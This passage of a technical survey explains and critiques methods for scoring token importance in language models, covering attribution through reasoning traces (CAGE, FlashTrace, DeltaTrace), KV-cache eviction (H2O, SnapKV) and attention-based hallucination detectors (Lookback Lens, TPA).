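A single backward pass returns only the last column, where "dog" and "black" look the same although they affected different words. "French" looks irrelevant there because its effects on all three words cancel out.

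Output tokens also contribute unequally to the sum. The gradient of a log-probability contains the factor $1 - p$, so a token with a probability of 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with a probability of 0.99, given the same contrast with its competitors. The total for a long answer therefore mostly reflects the tokens with lower probabilities, which may be choices of phrasing rather than the fact the analyst cares about. Summing over one sentence at a time reduces both problems, but an answer of 20 sentences then needs 20 backward passes.

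Gradient norms do not add up in the same way. If a token's gradients at two steps are (3, 0) and (0, 4), their norms are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The summed gradient is (3, 4), and its norm is 5. If the second gradient were (−3, 0), the norms would add up to 6, but the summed gradient would be zero. In general,

$$\lVert g_1 + g_2 \rVert \le \lVert g_1 \rVert + \lVert g_2 \rVert ,$$

and a single pass returns only the sum inside the left-hand norm. Any score that discards signs at each step has the same limitation, including the attention-times-gradient scores that replace negative values with zero.

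An analyst who needs the sizes can estimate them by giving each step a random sign before summing. Over many passes, the average squared norm approaches the sum of the separate squared norms. In the last example, equal signs give 0 and opposite signs give 36, which average to 18, or 9 + 9. A few dozen passes may be enough for a rough estimate, however long the answer is.

### Reasoning tokens absorb the scores

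Models that reason before answering create a second difficulty. For example, given the prompt *Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. How many are left?*, a model might write *3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10. The answer is 10.* It can copy the final "10" from the step before, so most of the score for that token goes to the model's own reasoning and little to the prompt.

Pan and colleagues examined this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the task, from the RULER benchmark of artificial long-context problems, the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text. It answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. With longer reasoning, the reasoning tokens' share of the score rose from about 80% to over 90%. Recovery, the proportion of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% of all prompt tokens, fell from 26% to below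 10%.

A random ranking would also recover about 10%, so the scores no longer helped to find the evidence. The reasoning's larger share of the total score can't explain the drop by itself, because recovery compares prompt tokens only with each other. If all the prompt tokens' scores had shrunk by the same factor, recovery would have stayed at 26%.

These figures are at most an illustration, since Pan and colleagues used only one example from the benchmark. It is also unclear which method produced the recovery figures, because Pan and colleagues name AttnLRP in the main text, but in the appendix they attribute the baseline in that chart to a method that masks parts of the input.

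Absorption is an error only if the analyst wants to include the prompt's effect on the reasoning. Suppose the analyst changes "4 pens" to "5 pens" but keeps the reasoning as written. The model will probably still answer 10, so a low score for "4" is correct. If the model may rewrite its reasoning, it will answer 13, and "4" matters a great deal. Gradients measure the effect with the reasoning held fixed. A backward pass can run from the position of "12" to the prompt because the vectors at that position contain information from the prompt. But it can't account for the prompt's influence on the model's choice to write "12", since choosing a token is a discrete step.

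Some users want to know which parts of the reasoning influenced the final answer. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* finds these parts with Integrated Gradients, then trains models on them alone. This requires scores for the reasoning tokens but not for the prompt. Someone tracing a wrong figure back to a document in the prompt needs to follow the influence through the reasoning.

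### CAGE: summing over every path

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces CAGE, which treats each piece of the prompt and the output as a point in a graph. An ordinary importance method first scores how much each earlier piece influenced each generated one. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. With $T_{ij}$ as the original score of piece $j$ for piece $i$, the result is

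$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, T_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, T_{ik})} .$$

For the pens problem, the direct influences might be:

| Generated piece | "3 boxes of 4" | "gives away 2" | "3 × 4 = 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| "The answer is 10" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The answer's direct scores for the two prompt sentences are only 0.05 each. The influence along a path is the product of its entries, and the total influence is the sum over all paths. The first sentence contributes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 to the second step. Its total for the answer is therefore 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58. The second sentence gets the remaining 0.42. Matrix algebra does this for all pieces at once:

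$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1} .$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

CAGE addresses absorption but still needs the full table of direct influences. Computing it with gradients takes a backward pass for every generated piece. Removal takes less computation at sentence level. For 20 prompt sentences and 10 generated ones, the table takes 30 runs: one on the original text and one for each sentence except the last, which influences nothing.

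The multiplication also loses information, as it does in rollout. If a sentence of reasoning states a price and a date, and the next step uses only the price, the source of the date still gets credit. Rescaling to 1 has a similar effect, because a piece that hardly depended on earlier text passes on as much credit as one that depended on it heavily.

The paper compares CAGE with adding up the direct scores for the prompt, using five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In deletion tests on maths problems, multi-step questions and lists of facts, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, and the smallest was from 0.185 to 0.184.

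CAGE's largest gains, averaging 40%, were on a different measure, the number of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 cases and slightly worse in the other three, for instance falling from 0.160 to 0.151 with Integrated Gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This measure favours evenly spread scores, so a method that correctly found one sentence much more important than the others would do badly on it.

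Using non-negative, rescaled scores helped with some methods but not others. When CAGE used removal scores for Qwen3-8B, omitting the rescaling worsened the deletion result from 0.186 to 0.212 (lower is better). With attention times Integrated Gradients, omitting it slightly improved the result, from 0.351 to 0.346.

### FlashTrace: adding attention before multiplying vectors

FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, also follows influence through the reasoning, but it never builds the full table. It explains a whole span of output tokens $S$ at once. In a given head, token $j$ contributes its value vector $v_j$, times the attention weight $a_{ij}$, to each position $i$ in the span. Because $v_j$ is the same for every position, the weights can be added first:

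$$Z_j = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, a_{ij}\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, a_{ij}\Big) v_j .$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of position $i$, which starts at 1 for each token of the answer. The method then adds up the span's own vectors in the same way to get $Y_S$ and scores token $j$ by how close its contribution lies to that sum, using the measure from ALTI:

$$\text{score}_j = \max\big(0,\ \lVert Y_S \rVert_1 - \lVert Y_S - Z_j \rVert_1\big) .$$

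For a span of $M$ tokens, a context of $N$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, handling each output token separately takes about $MNd$ operations per layer. Adding the weights first takes about $N(M + d)$. With 500 output tokens and a width of 4,096, adding the weights first takes about 450 times fewer operations.

The first round explains the answer and usually gives most of the score to the reasoning. The next round makes the reasoning the target and uses those scores as the weights $w_i$. If $s^{(k)}$ holds the prompt's scores from round $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share that went to the reasoning, the final scores are

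$$s = s^{(0)} + \rho_0\, s^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, s^{(2)} + \cdots .$$

If the prompt gets 0.1 of the score in the first round and 0.4 of the remainder in the second, its total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the other 0.54 remains assigned to the reasoning. Pan and colleagues stop after two rounds in their main faithfulness tests, whereas CAGE continues until the whole score has reached the prompt.

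The faster method has several drawbacks. One is that the output vectors can cancel when added together, before the method scores any tokens. Suppose two positions have the vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 1), and a token contributes (3, 0) to the first and nothing to the second. The token supplied three quarters of the first vector, but the two vectors add up to (0, 1), and measured against this sum, the token scores zero. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that they didn't see it harm their results.

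Like Grad-ELLM, FlashTrace credits a word with everything the layers take from its position, including information that came from other words. The scores have no sign, and they explain the span's hidden vectors, not the probability of particular words. Pan and colleagues found that the method does worst when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that formatting and connecting words can get too much credit. In such cases, they recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

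The main test of FlashTrace, RISE, masks prompt tokens in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-scored, and averages the probability of the original response across these steps. A lower score is better. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and Information Flow Routes, the best older method, scored 0.146. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 0.348 and 0.354.

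Information Flow Routes did better than FlashTrace on 6 of the 11 RULER tasks under a second metric, MAS, which also penalises scores whose sizes don't match the measured drops. All of these tasks used contexts of 1,024 tokens, which is short for a method meant for long texts. On HotpotQA questions, FlashTrace kept its lead at 4,096 tokens, with a RISE of 0.025 against 0.040.

The recursive step seems to contribute little. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace scored 0.127 without it, 0.128 with one recursive round and 0.133 with three. The corresponding MAS scores were 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209. Pan and colleagues describe the improvement from the first round as significant, but these figures don't support that. On this dataset, explaining only the final answer ranked the prompt tokens about as well as adding recursive rounds, even though the reasoning received most of the importance score.

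Adding up the span slightly reduces accuracy. A version that traces every reasoning token separately scored 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that following the reasoning can matter much more in other settings. It introduces VTRACE, a method for models that read images and text. VTRACE sums over all paths with a formula similar to CAGE's, but computes the direct influences from attention weights and value vectors, without a pass for each token. When it ranked image and text tokens together, leaving out the indirect paths worsened its average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Explaining all the generated tokens instead of one span raised its typical running time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

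### DeltaTrace: dividing the difference between two runs

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, returns to the summed log-probability. It runs the model once on the original prompt $x_1$ and once on a reference $x_0$, in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the prompt tokens under study. The response stays the same in both runs. The method then divides the difference

$$\Delta F = F(x_1) - F(x_0)$$

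among the replaced tokens in one reverse pass. Like DeepLIFT, it gives each operation the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the actual input, so each mention of "black" in the prompt about Rex would get one half.

DeltaTrace also has a rule for attention. If $P$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values, with bars for the averages of the two runs, the rule is

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar{V} .$$

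Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 in the reference run to 0.6 in the actual run, while a value rises from 1 to 5. Their product rises from 0.2 to 3, a change of 2.8. The value's share is the average weight times the change in value, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The weight's share is the average value times the change in weight, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. When the reference weight and value are both zero, each factor gets half, as in AttnLRP. The method has a separate rule for the softmax that also reproduces the change between runs exactly, so it loses no credit there, unlike AttnLRP.

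If $m_i$ is the slope that reaches token $i$ and $\Delta e_i$ is the change in its embedding, the final scores are

$$\text{score}_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i \text{score}_i = \Delta F .$$

The scores are signed and satisfy completeness, so an analyst can add them up for a sentence or a page. Liang and colleagues also derived rules for Gated DeltaNet, a layer that replaces attention with a running memory. By the last section's method of counting operations, the whole procedure, including recomputing each layer, takes roughly five times as many operations as generating the response, regardless of the response's length.

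The generated tokens are the same in both runs, so their scores are zero and they don't absorb any of the prompt's importance. But this is because DeltaTrace measures how the prompt affected the whole response, not which parts of the reasoning the answer depended on. In the pens problem, masking the prompt might lower the probability of "3 × 4" from 0.9 to 0.01, which adds 4.5 to $\Delta F$. The probability of the final "10", which the model can copy from its reasoning, might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, which adds 0.02. If the model also wrote a long digression about pens, the prompt words that led to it would get high scores even if the answer never used it.

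Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the examples that Pan and colleagues released. The table gives RISE scores for Qwen3-8B. The key and value tasks ask the model to retrieve numbers hidden in irrelevant text.

| Task | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Four keys | 0.115 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
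| Eight keys | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Eight values of one key | 0.205 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 0.153 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks, with the largest improvement over FlashTrace on MATH. It did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks with several keys, and with eight keys it also did worse than Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP. Liang and colleagues don't explain these results. On the eight-key task it recovered more of the hidden numbers than FlashTrace (13.6% against 7.7%), but random scores would recover about 10%. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, it had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks but again did worse on all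 the tasks with several keys.

DeltaTrace and FlashTrace with one recursive round are about equally fast. Over 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16. Peak memory was 18.8 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace.

### What the comparisons left out

Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace is over 130 times as fast as the most efficient older method, Information Flow Routes, at explaining 5,000 output tokens. They applied each older method to one output token at a time and averaged the results. For AttnLRP, a single backward pass from the summed logits would give the same average as 5,000 separate passes, as long as the scores keep their signs and aren't rescaled before averaging. Information Flow Routes can't use this shortcut because its closeness measure isn't linear. The speedup therefore holds for that method, but it doesn't show that FlashTrace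 is faster than a gradient method with a summed target.

AttnLRP was faster than FlashTrace on short answers, even without the shortcut. In the HotpotQA timings from the last section, FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds with 2,048 tokens of context and 9.12 seconds with 4,096, roughly three times as long as AttnLRP. Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace only against FlashTrace, so neither paper reports a time for gradient × input with a summed target, the simplest alternative.

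The faithfulness tests also put the older methods at a disadvantage. RISE and MAS measured the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, but the older methods explained only the final answer. DeltaTrace explained the same quantity that the tests measured, and its reference used the same end-of-sequence tokens that the tests used for masking. The choice of target makes a big difference. When Pan and colleagues had FlashTrace explain only the last token of HotpotQA answers, its RISE score rose from 0.033 to 0.214, which is worse than every older method in their comparison. The older methods' RISE scores in the two papers agree to within rounding, so the difference in targets also affects DeltaTrace's lead over them. Running AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients on the summed target would show how much of the improvement comes from the new methods themselves.

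Small changes in the test can reverse how methods rank. On the variable-tracking task with two steps and three parallel chains, Pan and colleagues reported a recovery of 70% for FlashTrace, 21% for AttnLRP and 14% for Information Flow Routes. Liang and colleagues used the same task and also counted the top 10% of tokens, but ranked only tokens from the body of the passage. Recovery was 72% for FlashTrace, 83% for AttnLRP, 81% for Information Flow Routes and 94% for DeltaTrace. In the first test, AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes had presumably given high scores to the question or to formatting tokens, which took up places in the top 10%. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for 87.5% of the questions, DeltaTrace for 85.4% and FlashTrace for 75.0%.

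CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace were each tested by their own inventors, on open models of at most 14 billion parameters. The comparison by Yuan and colleagues is partly independent, since they developed VTRACE but none of the older methods. They ran deletion tests on six sets of visual reasoning problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. FlashTrace did better than AttnLRP on five of the sets when image and text tokens were ranked together, but each method did better on three when only the image tokens were ranked.

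## Importance scores used during generation

An analyst explaining a finished answer can run passes from any token in it, but some systems need importance scores while the model is still generating text. A server running out of memory has to choose which cached tokens to discard before the next decoding step, and a monitor meant to stop invented facts has to act before the model generates more text based on them.

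Gradients are poorly suited to scoring tokens during generation because a backward pass at every step takes far more computation than generation itself. They also measure how sensitive an already computed logit is to each token, whereas the goal is to predict which tokens later steps will use. Attention weights don't directly measure future use either, but the model already computes them at every step.

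Gradients can still help if they are used beforehand to train a predictor. *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) removes prompt tokens partway through the layers, before the model has an output to differentiate, so it trains small networks to predict each token's gradient × input score from its hidden vector. Ten of these networks, each keeping 90% of the remaining tokens, remove about 65% in total. With Mistral-7B, this made the whole run 1.08 times as fast for prompts of 4,000 tokens and 1.75 times as fast for 128,000. The average score on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, fell from 42.3 to 39.8.

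### H2O: keeping the tokens with the most attention so far

The key-value cache grows with every token and every user. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, give the example of a 30-billion-parameter model that processes 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once and needs 180 GB for the cache. Their method fixes the size of the cache in advance. It reserves half the space for the most recent tokens and fills the other half with "heavy hitters", the tokens that have received the most attention so far. At step $t$, the score of token $j$ in a given head is

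$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{i=j}^{t} a_{ij} .$$

When the cache is full, each new token replaces the older token with the lowest score. The model can't attend to the discarded token again.

Because the score is a sum, it favours old tokens. A token that received 0.05 of the attention at each of 100 steps has a score of 5, while one that received 0.3 at each of 10 steps has a score of 3, even though the second token receives six times as much attention per step. Reserving space for recent tokens partly makes up for this.

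Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-30B with a cache of 20% of the usual size. Accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks was:

| Cache | COPA | OpenBookQA | PiQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.0 | 43.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| 20%, recent tokens only | 48.0 | 25.2 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| 20%, H2O | 84.0 | 43.0 | 78.5 | 69.1 |

H2O lost almost no accuracy, but these tasks don't need much of the prompt. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and removing all five lowered accuracy by only 1.2 to 5 points in another of the paper's comparisons. Keeping only recent tokens reduced accuracy to chance, probably because it discarded the attention sink at the start of the text. H2O's large lead over that policy may therefore owe a lot to keeping the first token.

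The smaller cache also speeds up generation. On an A100 with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, throughput rose from 494 to 919 tokens per second for a batch of 24 texts. It reached 1,161 for a batch of 64, which didn't fit in memory with the full cache.

### SnapKV: choosing before the answer begins

When the prompt is long and the answer is short, most of the cache comes from the prompt. *SnapKV* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) reduces this part once, after the model reads the prompt and before it writes anything. Each head scores the earlier tokens by the total attention they receive from an observation window, the last 16 to 64 tokens of the prompt. The method then replaces each score with the highest score among nearby tokens, keeps the top tokens, and adds the window. Using the highest nearby score prevents the cache from keeping a phone number's country code but losing the digits after it.

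With 16,000 input tokens and a batch of two, SnapKV made generation about 3.6 times as fast. The longest input that fit in the GPU's memory rose from 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, which Li and colleagues report as an 8.2-fold gain in memory efficiency. SnapKV doesn't reduce the computation needed to read the prompt.

These are LongBench results for Mistral-7B, where the inputs for the tested models averaged about 13,000 tokens:

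| Prompt tokens kept | HotpotQA | GovReport | Average of 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.8 | 32.9 | 42.6 |
| 4,096, SnapKV | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.4 |
| 1,024, SnapKV | 40.9 | 25.9 | 41.5 |
| 4,096, H2O | 36.5 | 30.0 | 40.4 |

Li and colleagues call SnapKV's losses negligible. That is fair for the average but not for GovReport, a set of government reports to summarise. When SnapKV kept 1,024 tokens, the GovReport score fell by 19% to 29% on all four models they tested. A summary draws on facts from the whole document, so perhaps no small set of tokens is enough.

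### Will the same tokens matter later?

Both methods rely on the assumption that the tokens the model has attended to so far are the ones it will need later. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing their policy with one that also counted attention from future tokens, and found the two equally effective. Li and colleagues tested conversations with prompts of over 3,000 tokens and found that, throughout the next 512 generated tokens, the tokens selected using their window overlapped heavily with those receiving high attention.

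The overlap dropped when the questions about the same document were different. A cache reduced for the question "What colour is Rex?" may keep "black" and lose "dog", so the model could fail on a follow-up question about what kind of animal Rex is. This is a problem in long conversations, where the system has to discard tokens before the user asks the next question.

Both checks also cover fairly short outputs, while a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens. *R-KV* (2025), which is designed for such models, scores cached tokens by the attention they receive from the latest generated tokens, so the selection can change as the reasoning progresses. It still relies on the assumption that highly attended tokens matter more, and it can't recover tokens it has already discarded. *DepthKV* (2026) selects tokens while the model reads the prompt, so it depends even more on importance persisting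 during generation. Tao and colleagues (2025) examined a related kind of persistence and found that in Llama 2, tokens with low gradient scores in early layers usually had low scores in deeper layers too. This supports discarding tokens partway through the network, but it doesn't show that a token will remain unimportant at later decoding steps.

### Adding the length of the value vector

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, applied a correction like that of Kobayashi and colleagues to cache eviction, multiplying each token's attention score by the size of its value vector:

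$$\text{score}_j = \Big(\sum_{i=j}^{t} a_{ij}\Big)\, \lVert v_j \rVert_1 .$$

With half the cache, the correction did better than H2O on 12 of 16 LongBench tasks for each of two 7-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 averaged 32.7 with the full cache, 31.8 with H2O and 32.2 with the correction. Vicuna averaged 31.8, 30.5 and 31.5, so the correction recovered about half of H2O's loss on Llama 2 and about three quarters on Vicuna. It needs only one extra number per value vector. Keeping just the first few tokens and the most recent ones scored 30.0 on Llama 2, so H2O's choice of tokens helps beyond preserving the attention sink.

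The new score required an exception for attention sinks. Their value vectors are close to zero, so the formula ranks them near the bottom, but discarding them makes the model perform worse. If a sink receives 0.9 of a head's attention weight, removing it multiplies every other weight by ten, and a head that had contributed almost nothing then outputs a large vector. Guo and colleagues therefore always keep the first few tokens, whatever their scores.

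Later results on value vectors are mixed. *SelKV* (2026) follows Guo and colleagues in treating attention alone as an incomplete measure. *KVCompose* (2025) found that value vectors differed in length by a factor of up to about 100. After testing scores that included these lengths, however, it concluded that attention alone was reliable enough for its own method.

### Lookback Lens: attention to the source

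A model that summarises a document sometimes adds details that the document doesn't contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that it attends less to the document when this happens. For each head at each step, they compute the average weight $A_{\text{context}}$ on a context token and the average weight $A_{\text{new}}$ on a token of the answer so far. The lookback ratio is

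$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}} .$$

The ratio compares averages per token, so it is not the share of attention that goes to the context. If 1,000 context tokens receive 0.9 of the weight and 100 generated tokens receive 0.1, the averages are 0.0009 and 0.001, and the ratio is only about 0.47.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 1,024 attention heads, so each step gives 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a stretch of text, then train a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of these averages, to predict whether the context supports that stretch. The labels came from GPT-4o and agreed with human judgements in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

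The table shows the detectors' AUROC on a task they weren't trained on. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one, so random guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Marked passages: summaries | Marked passages: questions | 8-token windows: summaries | 8-token windows: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
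| Hidden vectors, layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Large entailment model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

In the first two columns, the detectors scored passages whose boundaries GPT-4o had already marked. A live monitor doesn't have these boundaries and must score fixed windows, where even the best detector was only moderately better than guessing. On the tasks used for training, however, Lookback Lens scored 85 to 87 on windows, while hidden vectors scored 95 to 97, so the advantage of Lookback Lens is that it transfers better to new tasks.

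Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer generation. The model generates eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector selects one. It compares continuations rather than single tokens because the attention weights at a step are the same for every candidate token. This method raised the share of correct summaries on XSum, a set of news articles, from 49.0% to 58.6%. Computing the ratios takes little work once the weights are available, but generating eight candidates takes about eight times as many operations for the answer. The increase in time should be smaller, since the graphics card can process the candidates together.

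### TPA: dividing each token's probability

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, use more of the forward pass to detect unsupported answers. They multiply the hidden vector at each stage by the output matrix and apply the softmax, which gives the probability that the chosen token would have if the model stopped there. The change across each block is that block's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the final probability:

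$$P = \Delta P_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l} \left(\Delta P_{\text{attention}}^{(l)} + \Delta P_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(l)}\right) + \Delta P_{\text{norm}} .$$

The last term is the change caused by the final normalisation step. The method then splits each attention contribution among the heads, using a softmax over their effects on the token's logit. It splits each head's share among the user's question, the retrieved documents, the earlier answer and the current position in proportion to attention weight, which brings the total number of sources to seven.

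Suppose an attention block raises the probability of "noir" from 0.1 to 0.3, and its two heads change the word's logit by 2 and 0. A softmax over these two changes assigns the heads 88% and 12% of the 0.2 increase, or 0.176 and 0.024. If the first head puts three quarters of its attention weight on a retrieved document, the document gets 0.132 from that head.

Lu and colleagues average the seven numbers separately for nouns, verbs, numerals and other parts of speech, then train a classifier on the results. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, TPA's F1 score was 0.724 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, against 0.719 for the best competing method. The lead was much larger for Mistral-7B, at 0.870 against 0.800. On Qwen3-8B, TPA scored 0.601 and the better of two competitors 0.549. The comparison didn't include Lookback Lens, and TPA classifies whole answers instead of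 passages, so the two methods' published accuracies are weak evidence of which is better.

TPA computes its scores after generation. Extracting them took about 20 seconds per answer on an A100, partly because limited memory forced Lu and colleagues to process the tokens one at a time. A parallel version would be faster but would still need a projection onto the whole vocabulary before and after every block. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these projections take about four times as many operations per answer token as generating the token. Averaging the scores by part of speech also requires a finished answer. Lu and colleagues leave live monitoring to future work.

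### Useful signals and faithful explanations

A cache policy succeeds if the tokens it keeps are enough for the model to continue. With a 20% budget, the decisive word can rank anywhere in the top 20%, and the other words kept can be useless. If the text says "black" twice, keeping either mention may be enough. The model may even answer correctly without either, because SnapKV discards tokens only after the model has processed the whole prompt. By then, the vectors at "What colour is Rex?" may already contain the colour. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the discarded words were unimportant. An explanation of why the model wrote "black" has to identify the words the colour came from.

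The pruning method of Tao and colleagues also illustrates that imprecise scores can be good enough to remove text the model hardly needs. The method learns to imitate gradient × input, which often failed to find the subject in the verb-agreement test of Arras and colleagues.

A detector needs only a signal that tends to differ between supported and unsupported statements. Its labels record whether the document supports a statement, not whether the model used the document. A model can use a sentence from the document and still misstate it, or generate a fact from its training that the document happens to confirm. The lookback ratio may also count attention to an uninformative opening marker as attention to the context. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring new models through their attention maps, accurately calls the ratio a heuristic.

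TPA's scores add up exactly, but how the total is divided depends partly on the method's conventions. For example, a head that lowers the token's logit still gets a positive share when the block as a whole raises the probability. The normalisation term exists only because the method leaves out the final normalisation when it reads the intermediate vectors. Including that step each time would make the term zero and change the other contributions. Yet removing the term from the detector lowered its F1 score on Llama 3 by 5.8%. The term's meaning also depends on the model. A high normalisation score on numerals pointed to an unsupported answer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but to a supported one in the 13-billion version.

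Testing whether the lookback ratio reflects how much the model used the document would require an intervention, such as removing the relevant sentences and re-scoring the original answer. If the ratio does reflect this, statements with high ratios should lose more probability than those with low ones.
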